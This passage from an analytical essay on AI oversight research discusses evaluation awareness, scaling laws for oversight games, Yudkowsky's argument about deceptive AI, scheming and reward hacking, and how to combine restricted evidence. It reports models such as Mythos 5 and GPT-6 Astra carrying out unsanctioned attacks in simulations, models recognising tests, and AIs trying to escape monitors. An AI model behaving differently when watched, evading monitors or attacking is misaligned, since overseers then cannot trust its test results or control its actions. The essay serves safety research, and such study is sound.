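Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right. The model's stated belief may not have caused the behaviour, since Mythos 5 also attacked where it acknowledged harm to real people. And even if the belief is sincere, a deployed model could mistake a real situation for a simulation. But we cannot infer how often a deployed model would misbehave from how often it does so in simulations.

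Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models. This result is consistent both with models that never sabotage research and with models that would do so only outside a test.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the change comes from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. As tests become harder to recognise, the improvement should persist if training caused it and shrink if awareness did. Newer models also do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations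 more often than the company's earlier models.

### Realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

More realistic tests give a model less information about whether it is being tested, and so less scope to behave differently in deployment. Developers could build tests from real tasks, with the same tools and untidy files. They could also vary, one at a time, the cues that might reveal the test. If the model's behaviour changes, they have found a problem. Otherwise, they have ruled out a response to those cues but not to others.

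Two models may give identical answers in every test but represent the situation differently, and a tool that reads their internal activity might detect the difference. Santos-Grueiro accepts that such internal evidence could help, but warns that nobody has yet established how to distinguish a feature that reflects robust alignment from one that reflects behaviour specific to tests.

Suppose a tool that reads internal activity indicates that a model mistook 200 of 1,000 test runs for real use, and the model misbehaved in two of those 200. If it behaves in deployment as it does in tests it mistakes for real use, its estimated rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If up to half of the tool's 200 identifications could be wrong, the rate could be as high as 2%, with both instances of misbehaviour among only 100 correct identifications, or as low as zero, with neither among the correct ones. Before allowing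 for sampling error, the rate is therefore between 0% and 2%, whereas test results alone would leave it anywhere between 0% and 100%.

This calculation requires an upper limit on the tool's error rate. Researchers can measure that rate only on models whose beliefs or traits they already know, which usually means model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues found that the accuracy of such tools varies greatly with how researchers made the organism, and that the best results generally required a copy of the model from before it acquired the trait. Many deployed models have no such copy. Relying on a model's written reasoning instead would be risky, because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated.

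## What follows from many restricted results taken together?

A developer deciding whether to rely on an oversight method will have many experiments to consider, each restricted in its own way. If the experiments cover models of increasing ability, the developer can look for a trend and extend it to untested models. If they restrict different features of the target setting, the developer can combine their bounds. Both approaches require further assumptions.

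### Trends across models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for trends in four games. In each, an overseer called the Guard tries to stop an adversary called the Houdini. Many language models played both roles, and each received a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If G and H are the two sides' ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is

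1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected ratings to start flat, rise with general ability, then level off, because models below some level of ability can't play the game at all and models above a higher level already play as well as anyone can. Results from a simple game in which players take turns counting up to 21 roughly followed this pattern, with performance levelling off once models found the perfect strategy.

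| Game | Guard | Houdini | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge | Debaters | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers looking for a hidden enemy | The enemy | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Auditor looking for a hidden flaw in a program | Programmer who inserts it | Both improve, programmers faster | 10.0% |
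| Wargames | Monitor at a fictional AI company | AI trying to escape | Monitors improve, escaping AIs barely change | 9.4% |

The last column assumes nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches a model 400 points above the first. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each would give 64% overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate for the best number of steps. Even so, three of the four figures are very low, and the researchers point out that a judge who guesses would be right in half of all debates.

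These figures depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the tested models, with neither side's rating leveling off. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the strongest models tested have a general rating of 1,300, where the Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 100 points. Up to that rating, the Guard gained one point for every point of general rating and the Houdini gained none. The table gives three possibilities for models with a general rating of 1,700.

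| What happens beyond the tested models | Guard's lead at 1,700 | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines continue | 500 | 95% |
| The Guard stops improving at 1,400 | 200 | 76% |
| The Guard keeps improving, but from 1,400 the Houdini gains two points for every point of general ability | −100 | 36% |

All three fit the same data and are consistent with a flat-rising-flat curve. If we assume only that neither side gets worse, the Guard's chance of winning could be close to zero, because nothing limits the Houdini's improvement. If we also assume that the Houdini gains at most a quarter of a point for every point of general ability, the Guard's chance is at least 50%.

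The real trends may not be straight lines. The Wargames estimate could be too optimistic, because the flat line for escaping AIs might mean that ability doesn't help them, but it might also mean that no model was yet able enough to benefit. In Backdoor Code, stronger programmers were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they did not hide them any better. Their advantage would run out once every model could write working flaws, so that estimate could be too pessimistic.

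### A threshold between safe tests and dangerous models

Extending a trend is riskiest if something changes abruptly between the tested models and the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that this is the central difficulty of alignment. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited copy of his essay, researchers survive the failures of weak systems and so can learn from them. But alignment has to work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, so alignment achieved by training in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones.

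Yudkowsky expects that many problems will not appear in weaker systems, or will return after an early fix. One example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, he reasons, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear later. Some may appear only when an AI has a real chance of overpowering the people in charge. Researchers could try to create such problems early, as they do with model organisms, but they would have to foresee the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on the dangerous system.

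Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks researchers can still learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky also accepts in his essay that weaker systems can provide a lot of information, so the two mostly disagree about how much of it will still apply on the critical try.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI might become able to overpower people quite suddenly even if the tendencies that would lead it to try had developed over many generations of models. Current models already exploit weak judges and recognise some tests as tests, so researchers can study both problems before superintelligence exists.

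This reply supports step-by-step testing. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. The hope is that the difference in ability at each step stays small enough for the older agents to manage. Researchers could also predict how a method will perform on the next generation and then check, which would give the method a track record.

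A method's track record is weak evidence about a step unlike the earlier ones. If a method has worked on ten generations in a row, the formula that Hubinger used for relaxed adversarial training gives a 1 ÷ 12 chance, or about 8%, that it fails on the eleventh. But the formula assumes the same independent risk at every step, so it doesn't apply at a threshold, where the risk is different.

Small models can help predict some properties of larger ones but not others. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) cite a developer who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions work best for how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. They often fail when the training recipe changes. If a behaviour emerges only above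 a certain size, researchers cannot study it in smaller models. König and colleagues add that only larger-scale experiments can show whether a small-scale result holds at that scale.

Step-by-step testing is therefore most convincing for quantities that have changed smoothly over several generations, such as a judge's ability to spot mistakes. It is least convincing for behaviour that depends on whether a model believes it could misbehave without consequences, because that belief could change in a single step.

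### Combining bounds

Suppose three studies each give a range for the success rate of the same protocol in the target setting. The first gives 60% to 90%, the second 70% to 95% and the third 50% to 80%. Each range depends on a different assumption, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being true. If all three assumptions are true, the success rate must lie in the overlap, between 70% and 80%. A more cautious reader could accept any value that falls in at least two of the ranges, or in at least one.

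| Assumptions that must be true | Range for the success rate | Chance that enough are true, if they are independent | The same chance, if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 70% to 80% | 73% | 90% |
| At least two | 60% to 90% | 97% | 90% |
| At least one | 50% to 95% | 99.9% | 90% |

If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 0.73, so the overlap of the ranges is a risky conclusion. A wider range that covers all three is much safer, because it loses its support only if every assumption is false. But if the assumptions are either all true or all false, the wider range offers no extra protection, since the overlap is already right when they are true and none of the ranges has any support when they are false.

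If assumptions tend to be true or false together, a conclusion that needs all of them is more likely to hold than if they were independent, and a conclusion that needs only one is less likely to hold. The safety case for debate needs four claims to be true, so it would be stronger if the same evidence supported them all. Repeating an experiment in several ways is meant to protect against a flaw in any one version, but this works only if the versions have different flaws.

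Researchers can bound the answer without knowing how the assumptions are connected. If each of the three assumptions is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is between 70% and 90%, and the chance that at least one is true is between 90% and 100%. The chance that all three are true is 70% if no two are ever false together, because a conclusion that needs all three then fails in the most cases. If the assumptions were independent, the chance would be higher, at about 73%.

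### Evidence with a shared weakness

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer could reach a disastrous conclusion by combining studies that are each sound. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. All ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts at even odds and that each paper taken alone would halve the odds of scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose the reviewer still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the probability stays at 50%. Then the overall probability is

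0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051,

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 5%. A single study that didn't depend on the theory could do more.

Studies can share weaknesses because the AI agents that do the research learned from the same data or the same flawed reward model. Human reviewers may also have the same biases, and researchers in a field tend to use the same methods and concepts. Some connections are obvious, such as two papers using the same interpretability tool, but others are hard to detect. Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal them. For example, suppose one study's assumption is true if a first coin lands heads, another's if a second coin lands heads, and a third's if the two coins land differently. Any two of these assumptions are independent, but all three can never be true together.

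The conclusions of papers that share an assumption can all lose support at once. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and a new model might then learn to do so.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate does not solve this problem, because it tests single steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and connected judgements. If an AI agent selected a few key papers, the evidence would be easier to combine, but reviewers would have to trust the selection. The researchers suggest borrowing engineering methods for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and testing whether AI agents can predict sets of connected events.

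The debate experiments also share weaknesses. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both relied on verified quotations from a hidden story. The agreement between the two studies makes the finding about hidden stories more certain but adds little evidence about gaps in skill.

### Testing whether fixes carry over

Researchers can check whether a result carries over by testing it in settings that played no part in producing it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, did this for ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. They tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect scores on three to five benchmarks. They optimised a geometric mean, which falls to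 zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for reward hacking. The figure for deception was 82%. Each is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts, so some of the gain may be luck. The researchers then ran three further tests:

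- **A benchmark the agents never saw.** The top method did better than the original model on all ten problems.
- **Open-ended audits.** An AI auditor called Petri put the models in adversarial scenarios for up to five turns of conversation. The retrained models behaved better for almost every problem and length of conversation.
- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the larger model had 4.5 times as many parameters, 9 billion instead of 2 billion.

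The audits are the cleanest of these tests because the researchers made no choices based on them. For the larger models and the audits, the researchers used whichever leading method had scored highest on the unseen benchmark. They then used that benchmark again to score the larger models, so it was no longer a completely fresh test.

Some of the larger models also came from different developers, which makes their results more informative than if only size had changed. But a model with 9 billion parameters is still small, and nobody had to supervise work beyond human ability. The later title reflects these limits by dropping "reliably" and specifying "well-characterized" failures.

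In an experiment closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 developed its solution on this same model and used the audits as its target. The experiment shows that an AI agent can improve a production-grade model directly, but not that a method found on small models carries over to a large one. The automated weak-to-strong researchers tried that kind of transfer and found no measurable gain.

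The approach succeeded on all ten problems, but ten is a small sample. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all alignment problems, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% across all of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the researchers chose problems that others had already studied and built benchmarks for. Problems without benchmarks could be harder to fix, and the study doesn't bound how often the approach would fail on those.

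### Drawing tests at random

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) works out what a random sample of tests would establish. It describes what people want from an AI system as a large population of specific requirements, called proxies. Each proxy consists of a way of scoring errors, a range of situations and a limit on the average error. A self-driving car, for example, might have to imitate human drivers closely on ordinary roads and avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Imitating drivers more closely than required can't make up for failing the collision requirement.

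The aim is a model that violates as few of these requirements as possible. To check one, a developer draws requirements at random, tests each on fresh examples and accepts the model only if it passes every test. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to reject any model that exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements. If such a model may pass with a probability of at most δ, it is enough to use

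2 × ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ ε requirements, with ln 2 ÷ (2γ²) examples of each.

Setting ε and δ to 0.05 and γ to 0.1 gives 120 requirements with 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples in total. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or how it was trained.

The guarantee holds only if the developer draws the tests independently and does not change the model between the start of testing and the decision. A developer who fixes the failures and tests again needs a new sample. The developer also needs a population of tests to draw from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model. An agent that adapted its requirements to the model's behaviour might find more failures, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

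Even a correctly drawn sample is only as good as its population. A population with thousands of near-duplicates about politeness might contain very little about sabotage. If 1% of its requirements concern sabotage, a sample of 120 has a 30% chance of including none of them. The population may also leave out things that matter. Suppose it covers 80% of the relevant requirements, and the model violates at most 5% of those. It could still violate all of the missing ones, so the overall bound is

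0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24,

or 24%. A model that can recognise tests could also pass all 120 and still behave differently in deployment.

With random sampling, researchers rely on an assumption about how they chose many experiments instead of assuming that one experiment resembles the target. This assumption is easier to examine because other people can inspect the population and look for gaps. The August study came closest to this approach when its researchers varied the number of benchmarks. When the agents optimised for just one benchmark, their methods did not carry over.

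### What oversight papers should report

König and colleagues divide the ways a study of AI models can go wrong into four kinds. The sample may be too small, something other than the treatment may have caused the effect, the effect may not extend to the target model, or the experiment may have measured the wrong thing. With small models, the main risk is that an effect won't extend to larger ones. Replacing the treatment or the outcome with one that is easier to study risks measuring the wrong thing. When researchers combine several shortcuts, the risks add up. An experiment in which small models are told to lie in a debate before an AI judge could go wrong in most of these ways.

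A result from a small model can bound an effect in the target model, even if the effect differs between the two, as long as the direction of the error is known. For example, to study how much private training data a model reveals, researchers often fine-tune it on that data several times, although models usually see such data only once in pretraining. König and colleagues report that this tends to overestimate the leakage, so the result is still useful as a rough upper bound.

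Papers also need to describe the system around the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same instructions to help users check the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.7's score for this rose from 0.42 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of how well the instructions work. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that every paper state which deployed systems its evidence covers.

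Readers could work out bounds for themselves if papers on oversight reported:

- the target setting, and whether the result is meant as a lower bound, an upper bound or a prediction;
- each known difference from that setting, which side's options it restricts, which way it probably shifts the result, and the evidence for that direction;
- the models, instructions, tools and judges, with separate results for each judge;
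- how hard each side tried to win, since a lower bound needs a model near its most damaging and an upper bound needs an overseer near its best;
- the results of every participant and run, including those left out of the main analysis, and how often the judge accepted correct and incorrect answers;
- how many methods the researchers tried, which data they used to choose among them, and which test they left untouched;
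- the range of model abilities tested, with several possible curves for anything beyond it;
- how far the main assumption could be wrong before the conclusion changes;
- the datasets, models and assumptions shared with earlier studies, so that readers don't count the same evidence twice.

Researchers already have most of this information when they write the paper, so they can report it without new experiments. The hardest evidence to supply is about the direction of each difference and whether the model was close to as damaging as it could be. Both usually require another experiment, in which researchers remove one restriction at a time or train the model against the overseer.
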